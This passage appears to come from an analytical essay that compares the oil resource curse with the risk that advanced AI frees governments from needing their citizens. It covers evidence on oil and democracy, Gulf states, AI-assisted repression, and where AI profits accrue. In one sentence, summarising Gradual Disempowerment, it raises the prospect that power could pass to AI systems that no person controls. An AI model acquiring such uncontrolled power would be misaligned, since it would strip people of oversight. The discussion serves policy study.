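Victor Menaldo later developed this view more fully in *The Institutions Curse*. He argues that governments too weak to collect taxes have a special reason to court oil companies, which bring their own capital and engineers and pay large sums at a few points that officials can watch. Oil and bad government then occur together because badly governed states seek out oil. Mapon and Tsasa (2019), in *L'artefact de la malédiction des ressources naturelles*, borrow Menaldo's term and argue that the resource curse results from other curses, above all those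 of leadership and governance.

The objection is strong against studies that measure oil as a share of exports or GDP, including Ross's 2001 study. His five-year delay between the oil and democracy measurements helps establish which came first, but it cannot rule out that a weak state caused both oil dependence and a lack of democracy over several decades.

This objection is weaker against studies of how much oil a country produces per person. Oil companies hesitate to invest billions in a country where they might lose the field to a war or a new decree. Henning Bohn and Robert Deacon found in 2000 that undemocratic and conflict-ridden countries had less exploration and slower extraction, and Ross lists several later studies that agree. Rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries, and about twelve times as much in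 recorded mineral assets per person as low-income countries.

Misrule therefore biases the two measures in opposite directions. It raises a country's dependence on oil, which would exaggerate a curse, but it generally lowers production, which would hide one. Reverse causation thus has difficulty explaining why researchers find less democracy where production per person is higher. No doubt some weak governments attract oil companies, as Menaldo could answer, but his argument holds only if they outnumber the governments that frighten companies away, and the evidence on investment suggests that they don't.

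### What an oil state would be without oil

Michael Herb raised a different objection in 2005. Without oil, Saudi Arabia would probably be much poorer, and poor countries are less likely to be democratic. To judge whether oil made the country less democratic, a researcher should compare it with this poorer Saudi Arabia, not with a country that is equally rich for some other reason. Herb estimated how developed oil states would have been without their rents and concluded that the development oil brings might help democracy about as much as the rents harm it.

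In an invented example, a country earns 20,000 dollars per person, of which 15,000 comes from oil. Countries without oil score 8 for democracy on average if they earn 20,000 dollars per person, and 4 if they earn 5,000. If the oil state scores 4, it is 4 points behind countries as rich as itself but level with countries that earn what it might have earned without oil. Herb would say that oil has not changed how democratic its government is.

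Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad made a similar adjustment by another method and reached a different answer. Once they allowed for oil's effect on income, most of its apparent harm to institutions such as the rule of law disappeared, but its apparent harm to democracy remained.

Money itself may have little to do with why richer countries tend to be democratic. Growth usually comes with schools, cities and skilled jobs, and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argues that these make citizens better able to organise. He remarks that if wealth were enough, Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies (quoted in Ross's 2001 article). If he is right, oil income does less to promote democracy than Herb's calculation assumes, unless the government spends it on things like education.

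### Discoveries, prices and population counts

An ideal experiment would give oil to randomly chosen countries. Several researchers have looked for events that approximate this by changing a government's income for reasons that have little to do with how it governs.

In work published in 2011, Kevin Tsui used the timing and size of oil discoveries around the world to estimate oil's effect on democracy. A government can encourage drilling, but it cannot control how much oil is found. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about what Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after thirty years, or about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was larger where oil was of high quality and cheap to extract, which is consistent with the theory because such oil yields more rent per barrel.

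Very few countries have found close to 100 billion barrels. If the effect is proportional, a find of 5 billion barrels would lower the score by only 1 percentage point, too little to notice in any one country. Tsui's estimates were less precise when he divided each discovery by the country's population. This fits poorly with the theory that rulers use oil money to buy off citizens, because a billion barrels provides more money per person in Qatar than in Nigeria. It fits better with the theory that rulers cling to office because the total oil wealth is so large.

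**Price shocks.** Most exporters are too small to affect the world price of what they sell, so a sudden price rise gives them a windfall they did not cause. Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei tracked the price of each country's main commodity export, which was not always oil. Windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies. They made autocracies more autocratic, but almost entirely where the regime was only moderately entrenched. A government that has already banned parties and elections has little room to become more autocratic.

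Romain Wacziarg tested the "First Law of Petropolitics", the idea that oil-rich autocrats crack down harder as prices rise, and found no evidence for it. His result is compatible with Caselli and Tesei's if the effect is confined to one kind of autocracy, because averaging over all countries would dilute it. Large producers such as Saudi Arabia can also move the price themselves, which makes price shocks less of an accident. Kristopher Ramsay addressed this problem by using price changes caused by natural disasters in other oil-producing regions, and found that more oil income meant less democracy.

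The time span matters too. Ross concludes that a high level of oil wealth hinders democracy, while short-term increases have no consistent effect. A ruler needs years to build a security service or a system of patronage, and he may save part of a boom to spend when he faces a challenge later. A test for political change a year after a price rise would miss these effects. David Wiens and colleagues found that oil has a modest short-term effect on the survival of autocracies and a large long-term one. But more things change besides oil over a longer period, which makes the long-term effect harder to isolate. The best-identified studies therefore measure short-term effects, which the theory predicts least clearly.

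**Population thresholds.** Brazil's federal government gives each town a transfer that jumps at fixed population thresholds. A town with 10,189 people receives about a third more than a town in the same state with 10,188. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues compared towns just above and just below these thresholds, which should be alike in everything but the money. According to Ross, a 10 per cent rise in transfers went with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that federal auditors found in randomly chosen towns. The finding about less educated candidates, mentioned earlier, comes from the same study and may help explain why mayors in the towns that received more money won re-election more often.

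The comparison would fail if well-connected mayors could get their population counts raised by a few dozen people. If it holds, it is the cleanest evidence that outside money makes politicians behave worse. It supports one step in the argument, that officials misuse money they did not have to raise from voters. But it concerns federal transfers rather than oil revenue, and because a mayor cannot abolish elections, it cannot show that such money turns a democracy into a dictatorship.

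Caselli and Guy Michaels found something similar with actual oil income. Brazilian towns that received more oil money reported spending more on public services, but much of the money went missing, probably through patronage and theft.

### Three claims about oil and democracy

Anar Ahmadov combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. The effect was too large to dismiss and held up under different methods. Another group of researchers reran their analysis with many different sets of control variables and found that oil dependence was one of the few factors that remained associated with the type of government.

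These exercises make it unlikely that the link merely reflects one researcher's choices. But many of the studies use the same countries and years, so the 246 estimates amount to far fewer than 246 independent tests, and averaging them would not remove any bias they share. Ross warns that there are dozens of ways to measure resource wealth, which makes it easy to pick one that gives the desired answer.

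A lower average score also doesn't show how oil affects democracy. Oil might help autocratic regimes survive, prevent autocracies from becoming democratic, or bring down existing democracies. The first two differ because an autocracy can fall without a democracy taking its place, as when an Islamic republic replaced the shah's monarchy in Iran.

Suppose that of 100 autocracies without oil, 20 fall to other autocrats over a decade, 15 become democracies and 65 survive. Of 100 with oil, 10 fall to other autocrats, 15 become democracies and 75 survive. In this example, oil keeps ten more regimes in power but doesn't change how many become democracies.

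#### Oil keeps autocracies alive

The claim that oil helps autocrats stay in power is the best supported of the three. Wright, Frantz and Geddes found that when a country's oil wealth increased, its regime was less likely to lose power to rival autocrats. They also found that oil income raised military spending in dictatorships, which may discourage coups by keeping officers content. Studies of individual leaders have found that oil helps authoritarian rulers stay in office longer.

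Benjamin Smith argues that an oil boom strengthens a regime that already has a strong ruling party or coalition, but does little for one that has not yet built one. Even where oil helps a regime last longer, freedom from taxation may not be the reason. Several economists have proposed models in which oil income makes office more valuable, so a ruler spends more to keep it, even if his citizens have never paid taxes or asked for a vote.

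#### Oil stops countries becoming democratic

Ross considers this oil's most robust effect on politics. Between 1960 and 2008, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a lasting transition to democracy. Many of the countries behind this pattern are in the Middle East and North Africa, but it also includes Russia, Angola, Gabon, Brunei and Malaysia. The evidence is strong for the level of oil wealth since about 1980, but weak or absent for earlier decades and for short-term changes in oil wealth.

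Wright and colleagues found that oil-rich autocracies were less likely than others to democratise after 1980. But when they followed the same countries over time, they found that autocratic regimes survived longer as oil wealth rose because rival autocrats overthrew them less often. The chance of democratisation did not clearly fall. Lasting features of oil-rich countries may therefore explain some of the difference in democratisation between them and other countries. Oil wealth may also change too slowly within a country for this method to detect its effect.

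The harm to democracy also appears to be limited to fewer resources than Ross first thought. In 2001 he found that metals and other minerals did as much harm as oil, but by 2015 he reported that petroleum was the only resource consistently linked to less democracy. Nobody has carefully tested why. One possibility is that few other minerals produce as much rent. State ownership alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because it should have the same effect when the state owns a copper company.

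#### Oil destroys established democracies

The evidence for this claim is weak. Some studies even find that oil stabilises democracies, and Caselli and Tesei found that windfalls left them unchanged. Functioning institutions may stop officials from keeping the money. Jørgen Andersen and colleagues found that when oil and gas rents rose, deposits in foreign tax havens grew from autocracies but not from democracies.

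There are too few cases to be confident either way. Andersen and Ross list eleven countries that were significant oil producers in 1960 and remained so. Seven of them, Gabon and six countries in the Middle East, were not established democracies. Of the other four, Canada and the United States had long had elected governments before oil became important to them, and Trinidad has kept its elected government since independence in 1962. Only Venezuela's democracy broke down, and its party system began to fail while oil income was falling.

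## The argument that AI would free states from their people

Oil gives a ruler money, but he still needs people to collect customs duties, run hospitals and guard the palace. Several writers argue that advanced AI could affect politics more than oil has, because it could do a state's work as well as provide income. They apply the argument to dictatorships and also to established democracies, which oil has seldom brought down.

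### How the versions differ

The computer scientist Andrew Ng made an early version of the argument in *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a 2023 letter to his newsletter's readers. He describes a ruler who hires foreign contractors to extract his country's oil and spends the proceeds on security forces. Most of the population produces little that the ruler needs, so he has little reason to educate them or protect their rights. Ng worries that within a few decades AI could put many people elsewhere in the same position, particularly in less democratic countries. He sees the danger in unequal access to AI, because more people could go on producing something of value if AI tools were cheap and people knew how to use them.

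Rudolf Laine argued in late 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can, could let money buy the equivalent of talent directly. Today, he wrote, money is a poor substitute for talent, because a rich person or a government must find able people and persuade them to help. After AGI, people without capital would lose their main way of rising in society. His essay became a chapter of Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which warns that today's power structures could become permanent.

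Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power by voting or rebelling. Drago's earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, gives the example of Silicon Valley companies that do their employees' laundry. The laundry earns the company almost nothing, but it may stop an engineer from leaving for a competitor. If AI could do the engineer's job, the company would have no reason to offer the laundry or the salary, and the state would have less reason to pay for the engineer's education. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than oil's, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to manage them.

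*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could make governments less responsive to their citizens even without a greedy ruler. It argues that people influence institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also because institutions cannot run without human work. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been present. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, officials and soldiers, and the paper argues that AI could provide a substitute for each. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would then have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented. Governments might adopt AI only to save money or keep up with rival states, and lose touch with their citizens as a side effect.

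The political scientist Cullen Hendrix, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, made the comparison in Foreign Policy in 2026. According to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, he advised anyone curious about AI's future to look at petrostates, countries whose economies and governments depend mostly on oil. The newspaper's column describes a wealthy society in which citizens lose their voice because they no longer take part in production.

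The writers also disagree about who would end up with power and how badly other people would fare. Ng describes a ruling class, while Drago and Laine expect states and companies to hold power, at least at first. Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could pass to AI systems that no person controls. Drago and Laine fear that most people would be unable to support themselves. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people stay wealthy but lose influence over the economy.

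### The argument in five premises

Put together, the versions rest on five premises:

1. AI does most paid work more cheaply than people can.
2. The income from this work goes to a few owners.
3. The state lives on that income.
4. A state that needs neither its people's work nor their taxes stops investing in them, and stops answering to them.
5. AI also replaces the soldiers, police and officials who could refuse orders.

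The five premises are not independent. If AI can do most paid work, it can probably do most of what officials do, since much of their work consists of reading files and applying rules. Multiplying the premises' separate probabilities therefore probably understates the chance that all five are true. If each had a 70 per cent chance, this method would give about 17 per cent. A weaker version of the argument also needs fewer premises. Ng's dictator, for instance, still employs human security forces.

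### Would people still earn anything?

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone must still decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI could do both kinds of work, which would leave displaced workers with no other jobs to move to.

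The historical record favours the sceptics. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that the labour share in the United States has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century, through electrification and the spread of computers. They answer that none of those technologies competed with people at nearly every kind of mental work. That may be right, but it makes the first premise a forecast about a new kind of technology, for which the past offers little direct evidence. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement by AI in the United States so far, although employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

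Economists often argue that people would have work even if AI were better at everything. As long as computers are scarce, it pays to use them where their advantage is greatest and leave other tasks to people. But wages for those tasks could be very low. Suppose AI can do an hour's worth of a bookkeeper's work for 2 dollars. No employer would then pay a human bookkeeper more than 2 dollars an hour, and a 25 per cent tax on that wage would bring the state at most 50 cents. Everyone could have a job while the state received almost nothing from their work. For the political argument, then, a fall in labour's share of income matters more than unemployment.

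Some work may keep its value because customers want a person to do it. Most parents, for example, would probably prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine accept this but reply that a state that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to fund schools, and that parents without wages cannot pay the fees. Their reply assumes that families have no other income. If families owned shares in AI companies, they could hire the teachers themselves, so this premise supports the argument only if the next one also holds.

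### Who would receive the income, and whom the state would depend on

The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that AI companies will want to sell to as many people as possible, as the carmaker Tesla does. Ng replies that Tesla sells only to people who earn enough to buy a car. If AI took away people's earnings, companies would lose the incentive to serve them. Drago and Laine suggest that companies and governments could then trade mainly with one another, in land, energy, computers and robots, and leave most consumers out.

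Other critics doubt that AI companies would receive much rent. An oilfield keeps its value whatever its owner does, but an AI model may soon lose its value when a competitor releases a better or cheaper one. A company that must keep spending to stay ahead is more like a manufacturer than a landlord. If competition pushed the price of AI down to its cost, much of the gain would go to buyers of AI services and to the owners of anything that stayed scarce, such as land or electricity. Those owners might also be few, so competition among AI companies would not by itself spread the income widely.

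Even if the income did go to a few owners, the state would not necessarily be as free as an oil monarchy. A ruler with a national oil company owns the source of his money, while a government that taxes AI companies depends on companies that may be able to leave. Bates and Lien argue that taxpayers who can move their assets get a better bargain from the state, and their argument applies directly to AI companies.

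Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from AI companies and 20% from everyone else. If the companies can move half their profits abroad and other taxpayers can withhold a quarter of what they owe, the companies could cost the government 40% of its revenue and everyone else could cost it 5%. Such a government might respond readily to demands, but mostly to the companies' demands, and the result would be closer to oligarchy than to a ruler who needs nobody. If the companies moved most of their profits abroad, the government would be short of money. The companies' bargaining power has limits, though, because data centres and power stations are hard to move, and a government with soldiers could seize them, as oil exporters did with foreign wells in the 1970s.

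### A test in the Gulf

The fourth premise is that the state stops investing in its people and stops answering to them. The Gulf monarchies are a good test of both claims, because their governments have needed little work or tax from their own citizens for half a century.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a tax on the use of AI. They describe Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that earn most of their income from oil rents and where most citizens live in "abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who study welfare in oil states, report that child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average. The mistake confuses powerlessness with poverty, since Omanis have little say in who governs them but have benefited greatly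 from public spending.

The two outcomes are even more clearly separate in Qatar. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's column, oil and gas make up about 40 per cent of the country's economy and 80 per cent of government revenue but employ only 2 per cent of the workforce, most of them foreigners. Qatari citizens are among the richest people in the world. In 2021 they voted for members of the national advisory council, the Shura Council, for the first time. According to BTI, the Bertelsmann Foundation's index of political and economic change, a constitutional referendum in November 2024 abolished these elections before another was held. The official result was 90.6 per cent in favour.

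That result may mean that comfortable citizens cared little for elections to a council with limited powers, or that they thought it unwise to vote against the ruler's proposal. In either case, the government could end the elections without fearing a loss of revenue. BTI also describes a weaker need for foreign approval. In December 2024, Qatar warned the European Union that it would stop supplying gas if the EU applied a law on companies' human rights and environmental duties to Qatari firms.

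Kuwait has been the partial exception. Its merchants had influence before oil, and from 1963 it had an elected parliament that could question and remove ministers, though its emirs suspended it for years at a time. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. For most of six decades, a state that barely taxed its citizens had a parliament that could obstruct it, which counts against the idea that oil income makes representation impossible. But because Kuwaitis paid almost no tax, they could not put pressure on the emir by withholding it when he closed the parliament.

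The Gulf record therefore contradicts the claim that such states stop investing in their people. It fits the claim that they stop answering to them, but supports it only weakly, because most of these countries had no democracy to lose. Gulf states have kept their citizens comfortable and without power for decades, but this does not show that citizens who already choose their government would come to accept the same condition.

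A small citizen population also makes generosity cheaper. NEPF's *Artificial Labour Markets in the Gulf* estimates that citizens make up about 12 per cent of Qatar's 2.9 million people, or roughly 350,000. Qatar's economy is a little over 200 billion dollars, and its oil and gas production comes to about 230,000 dollars per citizen. To produce as much per person, the United States would need an AI industry more than twice the size of its present economy. A country could keep people comfortable for far less, but a large democracy would have to divide its AI income among many more people than Qatar does its gas income.

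Most of Qatar's residents receive no such share. They are migrant workers with no route to citizenship, and the state needs their work but can send them home if they cause trouble. Mandiner's *Gazdagság munka nélkül* (2026), a Hungarian commentary, concludes from this that benefits in such a system depend on official status. It warns that in an AI equivalent of the petrostate, one computer system could manage benefits, access to health care and digital identity while measuring political obedience. A government could then threaten an opponent's income without taking anything from anyone else, whereas cutting a public service would also hurt its supporters.

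### Why some rulers still spend on their people

Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea to explain why a ruler in the Gulf would be generous to his citizens if he needs neither their work nor their taxes. Both countries received slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. The autocrats who governed them during that period had taken power in the 1970s, when both countries were desperately poor. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 109 in 2010, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

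Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar, and he had reason to win over people who might join it. Equatorial Guinea's president faced no comparable movement. On this account, rulers invest in people who might revolt as well as in people who bring them revenue.

This pair is more useful than the contrast between Norway and the Congo that Drago and Laine also use. Readers objected online that those two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions saved Norway from the resource curse. The objection is sound, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, while the Congo had been through a brutal colonial regime, a long dictatorship and two wars. Drago and Laine's figure of $24 trillion for the Congo's minerals also refers to deposits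 still in the ground, which can't fund schools or soldiers.

Drago told readers who doubted the analogy that he claims only that AGI would create incentives much like those of the resource curse, not that it would literally behave like a resource. That answers complaints that AI has no mines or fixed reserves. It doesn't answer the objection about Norway and the Congo, because testing whether rent changes a government's behaviour requires cases in which little else differs. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match, though they too differ in history, region and population size.

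If fear of revolt explains Omani welfare, people could keep some influence after they stop being useful. Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on this. Concessions made out of fear leave the incentive in place, and a government can withdraw them when the danger passes. They also expect AI to help states detect threats early, and armed drones to make uprisings hopeless. The first two reasons already apply to oil states, yet the Gulf monarchies have kept up their spending for decades. The prediction that AI would be worse than oil therefore rests mainly on the third reason, which is part of the fifth premise.

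### Elections, and officials who want more than revenue

Established democracies spend heavily on people who do no paid work. Rich countries on average devote a larger share of national income to public pensions than to schools. Most retired people will never work again, and many receive far more from the state than they pay in tax, but governments protect their pensions, partly because retired people vote in large numbers. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter earns a wage, so citizens might use elections to claim a share of AI income.

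This objection is stronger than the general observation that democracy has survived economic change before, but retired people have allies who still work. Workers have parents and expect to retire themselves, so they also want the pension system to last, and they can strike to defend it, as French workers have done repeatedly. If almost nobody worked, people would have to rely on votes alone to protect their benefits.

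*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* also argues that democracies' survival of past technological shocks is weak evidence that elections would survive a change in who holds power. The essay cites research on seven datasets from the social network X, covering major events between 2018 and 2021. On average, the researchers classed about 20 per cent of participating accounts as bots, and about 43 per cent during the American election of 2020. Democratic institutions did not collapse, but propaganda and automated accounts manipulate information within a system whose balance of power stays much the same.

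Oil states offer slightly better evidence. Crude oil provides about 90 per cent of state income in Iraq, which Harvard's Belfer Center calls a textbook rentier state. Yet Iraq has held contested elections since 2005, and prime ministers have left office after them. The elections began under American occupation, and the winning parties divide ministries and public jobs among their supporters. Iraq's experience suggests that a government can depend on oil income and still hold competitive elections, but that voters gain only limited control over how it spends the money.

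The fourth premise is also too narrow about what officials want. A minister may want to keep voters happy, serve a religion, be remembered well or make the nation look strong. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has shown that many European and Latin American governments set up mass primary schooling before they became democracies, often after internal conflict, in the hope that schools would teach obedience. Her evidence weakens the claim that governments invest in people only for the sake of future tax receipts. It is not very reassuring, however, because rulers who want obedient subjects do not want citizens to have power over them.

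Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about motives by arguing that officials and companies that insist on keeping people involved will lose ground to competitors that do not. Drago and Laine similarly argue that a state that taxes AI to support its people could fall behind one that spends the money on more AI.

The strength of this argument depends on how intense the competition becomes. A company that pays too much for labour can fail within a few years, but a rich country can spend generously for generations without a rival conquering it, as Norway has done with its oil revenue. If AI gave a large and growing military advantage to whichever country invested most in it, governments would be far less able to act on other motives.

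### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Despite the shah's military spending, his last government fell in February 1979 when the Iranian army declared itself neutral. Soldiers may refuse to fire because their relatives are in the crowd, or because they expect the ruler to lose.

According to a common explanation, set out in the forum essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, democracies avoid civil war because a movement with a chance of winning by force also has a chance of winning an election, so it has less reason to fight. This works best when armies need many willing people, because votes then roughly measure fighting strength. Suppose one party has 70 per cent of the voters and another has 30. If both would have to recruit soldiers from their supporters, the smaller party has good reason to accept defeat. But if the smaller party controls an army of machines, it can no longer judge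 from the vote who would win a war.

AI could also change a ruler's relations with his officials. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky, describing work with the security expert Bruce Schneier, writes that capable subordinates are dangerous to dictators, since a general who can win a war can also lead a coup. Dictators therefore tend to choose loyal but mediocre subordinates, and govern badly as a result. AI could help them by watching subordinates or replacing them.

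Governments have begun, on a small scale, to use AI to monitor officials and to replace staff. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. The head of the Russian state broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters are not real people, and noted with approval that they need no salary. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. If the plan succeeds, a state that already needs little tax from its citizens will also need fewer of them as officials. The announcement doesn't show that the plan will work, though. Many Gulf citizens also hold public jobs that exist partly to keep them content, so a ruler who automated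 those jobs would still have to pay the people who had held them.

The main difficulty is that a ruler who wants to use machines against his officials needs those officials, or others like them, to install and run the machines. Local governments began to drop Zero Trust in 2019, for example, under pressure from the bureaucrats it was monitoring.

Gunitsky argues that AI systems will need engineers and data scientists for the foreseeable future, so a ruler who replaces his henchmen with AI will still have to trust the people who run it. A small group is easier to pay well. Suppose a ruler spends 1 billion dollars a year on loyalty. That would give 100,000 police officers 10,000 dollars each, or 500 engineers 2 million each, so a rival would find the engineers much harder to bribe. But one disloyal engineer might be able to disable the whole system, which no single police officer could do.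 Automation would probably reduce the danger of mass refusal and increase the danger of betrayal by insiders, at least until AI could maintain itself.

### What AI has done for repression so far

The best-known evidence comes from *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 study of China by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They matched more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. In the months after unrest in an area, local police bought more facial-recognition AI.

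Beraja and his co-authors used the weather to test whether the purchases worked, because more people protest when conditions are good and the police cannot control the weather. They found that weather favourable to protest led to less unrest in places where the police had previously bought more of the technology, and that companies with police contracts went on to develop more software for both commercial customers and the government. Unrest thus led to purchases that funded better technology, which helped to reduce later unrest, much as oil rents pay for the police who protect the oil.

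The study gives good reason to think that AI can make repression more effective, but it measured unrest using news reports, so a place where journalists had become more cautious might look calmer than it was. Also, police can use facial recognition to identify whom to arrest, but human officers still make the arrests. The study is therefore more relevant to whether AI makes repression easier than to whether AI will replace the people who could refuse to take part in it.

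Later research suggests the technology is spreading. The same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import facial-recognition AI from China, particularly in years of unrest. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues examined more than 40,000 papers and patents in computer vision, the branch of AI that analyses images, and found that this research increasingly fed into surveillance. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* reports that facial recognition and movement tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities have combined biometric records, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor Uyghurs.

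As its title indicates, the PRIO piece doesn't present the autocrats' advantage as decisive. Anastasopoulos and Lian likewise argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts described one such weakness in 2023. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so a government that censors heavily leaves its AI with poorer data about public opinion. In Egorov and colleagues' work on press freedom, an oil-funded dictator could do without much information about his officials. Failing to detect a rebellion would harm him more, so poor data could remain a problem even if AI supplied all his income.

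Citizens can use AI too. In *AI and democracy* (2026), the economist Lionel Page suggests that AI could check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, work that now takes time and expertise. Page presents this as the hopeful scenario, alongside a darker one that resembles Orwell's *1984*. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, calls AI a crucial tool of repression but adds that it helps activists to organise and makes corruption much harder to hide.

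Exposing a corrupt minister helps most where voters can dismiss him, or where his colleagues fear a strike, a tax revolt or a mutiny. If AI removed those three threats, the value of exposure would depend largely on whether elections still worked. In a country without working elections, people might know more about their government than ever but have fewer ways to act on what they know.

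## Who owns AI, and who is trying to

Auty's contest needs a prize that a faction can take and keep, such as an oilfield. Soldiers can hold an oilfield, hired engineers can run it, and nobody can copy it or move it abroad. AI is harder to classify because it consists of several businesses that depend on one another. Some companies design and make chips, and others install them in data centres. Developers use the data centres to train and run models, and other companies build the models into applications such as coding tools. One of these businesses may earn a large rent while competition leaves little for the others.

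| Property | Oilfield | Advanced chips | Data centres | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | A few sites | One dominant designer, very few factories | A handful of very large owners | A few leaders, many followers | Low |
| Ease of seizure | High | Low, because production spans several countries | High for the buildings, lower for their future supply of chips | High for a copy, low for the ability to improve it | Low, since there is little to seize |
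| Mobility | None | Factories fixed, designs and profits mobile | Low once built | Very high | High |
| Need for skilled workers | Modest, and contractors can supply them | Very high | Modest once built | High, though few people | Varies |
| Can rivals copy it? | No | Slowly | Yes, with enough money and electricity | Often within months | Usually quickly |

### Chips earn most of the visible rent

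The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. In the three months to 25 October 2026 it had revenue of 115.8 billion dollars and net income of 65.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing what it sold, was 74.8 per cent.

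According to the company's regulatory filing for the previous quarter (Nvidia, 2026), out of every 100 dollars of sales, production cost 25 dollars, research and administration cost about 9, and the remaining 66 were operating profit. If an ordinary manufacturer needs 15 dollars of profit to stay in business, about 51 of the 66 are rent. That is about 51 per cent of the sale price, compared with 86 per cent in the earlier example of a 70-dollar barrel of oil.

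But a government could not take those 51 dollars as safely as it could take the oil rent. Nvidia would keep selling the chips it had already designed, but investors would have less reason to pay for the next design. Economists call this kind of income a quasi-rent, which is a surplus once the product exists but had to be expected for the product to get made. Chip designs also lose their value within a few years, so a ruler who took all the profit would soon be left with an obsolete design.

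Seizing Nvidia would be difficult too. It owns designs, software and contracts, while TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. No single government controls all three companies, and many of the engineers could leave. The United States has the strongest position because it can forbid exports, but being able to stop production or trade doesn't mean it could keep them going.

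Competition could also reduce the rent. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and AMD sells chips that compete directly with Nvidia's. There is little sign of this in Nvidia's accounts so far, although Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expected its gross margin to slip to between 71 and 72 per cent in the following quarter. Nvidia also depends on a small group of buyers who have the money and the motive to find another supplier. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, supplied 60.1 billion dollars of its revenue in the October quarter, or 56 per cent of its data-centre sales.

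### Data centres are the part most like oilfields

Data centres are hard to move and easy to seize, and they also have few owners. Nvidia (2026) said in its August earnings call that the five largest hyperscalers were likely to spend nearly 800 billion dollars on buildings and equipment in 2026 and 1.3 trillion in 2027.

That spending makes the owners powerful, but it doesn't show that they earn a rent. If what they bought in 2026 lasts five years on average, they need 160 billion dollars a year to recover the 800 billion. They would earn a rent only if customers paid well over that amount plus an ordinary return, for instance because nobody else could get enough electricity.

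Dell (2026), in *Death to data centers?*, expects a less comfortable outcome for investors. He compares AI with American shale, where companies raced to drill, many went bankrupt, output doubled and prices moderated. Consumers gained more than many shareholders did. Dell runs an investment firm that owns gas wells, so he has an interest in new data centres that need power, but the shale history is still a good reason not to treat heavy investment as proof of future rent.

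His comparison also shows a difference in who owns the resource. On a typical well operated by one of his firm's companies, a quarter of the revenue goes to the owners of the minerals underneath, most of them individuals and families. AI has no obvious equivalent. People who live near a data centre own neither the chips nor the models, and they can bargain mainly by refusing permission to build. New York's governor, for example, has imposed a moratorium on new hyperscale data centres.

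This bargaining power is greatest before construction. In the 1970s the economist Raymond Vernon called a similar pattern in mining and oil the "obsolescing bargain". A company can demand good terms before it invests, but once it has invested, the government can demand more. Data centres should follow this pattern only in part, because a government that took one over would soon need new chips, which the suppliers could refuse to sell. An oil ministry that took over a well could pump from it for decades.

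### Models lose their lead quickly

The leading model developers have large revenues. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, had passed 65 billion dollars. In September, Axios put OpenAI's at close to 70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Even if both are right, Nvidia's revenue for the October quarter, multiplied by four, comes to 463 billion, more than three times the two developers' combined total. Developers also spend much of their revenue on computing, so it is a poor measure of their rent.

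Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from 20 dollars per million tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. This drop is weaker evidence of competition than it looks, because the cost of running such a model also fell, and a seller whose price and cost fall by the same percentage keeps the same percentage margin.

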